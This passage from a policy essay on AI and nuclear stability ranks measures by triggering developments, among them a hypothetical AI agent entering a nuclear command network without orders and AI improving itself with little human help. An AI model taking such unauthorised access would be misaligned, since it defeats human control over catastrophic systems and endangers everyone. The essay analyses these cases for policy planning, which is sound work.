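Some measures depend on AI that does not yet exist. These include a verified slowdown of AI development, treaty inspection that relies heavily on AI, and new ways to protect submarines from much better detection. Research on all three can start now. Large commitments should wait for better evidence, except where delay would be dangerous, as with submarines that take a decade to design.

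### Developments that should change the order

Repeated success in tracking submarines or mobile launchers would be the strongest reason to make survivable forces the top priority. A defender would need more varied hiding places and perhaps more launchers, which would make a freeze less attractive. Giving up prompt launch would also become harder, which is a reason to do it while retaliatory forces are still secure.

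If an AI agent entered a nuclear command network without orders, controls on agents and the ban on autonomous attacks should come first. Governments would not need to wait for damage, because the intrusion would show that existing limits had failed. If there were proof that a regime had let software launch nuclear weapons, a launch ban would also become urgent, because Singer's best argument against it would no longer hold.

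Policymakers should give limits on the AI race higher priority if AI begins to improve itself with little human help, or if one state's lead starts to grow quickly and its rivals respond with threats. A lead on commercial benchmarks would be a much weaker reason to do so, because the risk of nuclear war depends on whether governments believe that waiting will leave them defenceless.

Good trial results could also change the order of priorities. If trials showed that AI reduced the number of false alarms reaching leaders, even when officers were tired and the data was unfamiliar, governments would have a reason to use more of it in warning systems. If the trials went badly, governments should remove it from those systems.

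Recognising such developments may be difficult. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive traces, but analysts disagreed about what they meant. Panda writes that President Truman seems to have doubted that the Soviets had a bomb long afterwards, and expects that news of an AI breakthrough might also spread slowly. Because somebody will have a reason to dispute the evidence once a crisis has begun, governments should decide beforehand what would move a measure up the list, such as the number of submarines a rival has tracked or the kind of network an agent has entered.
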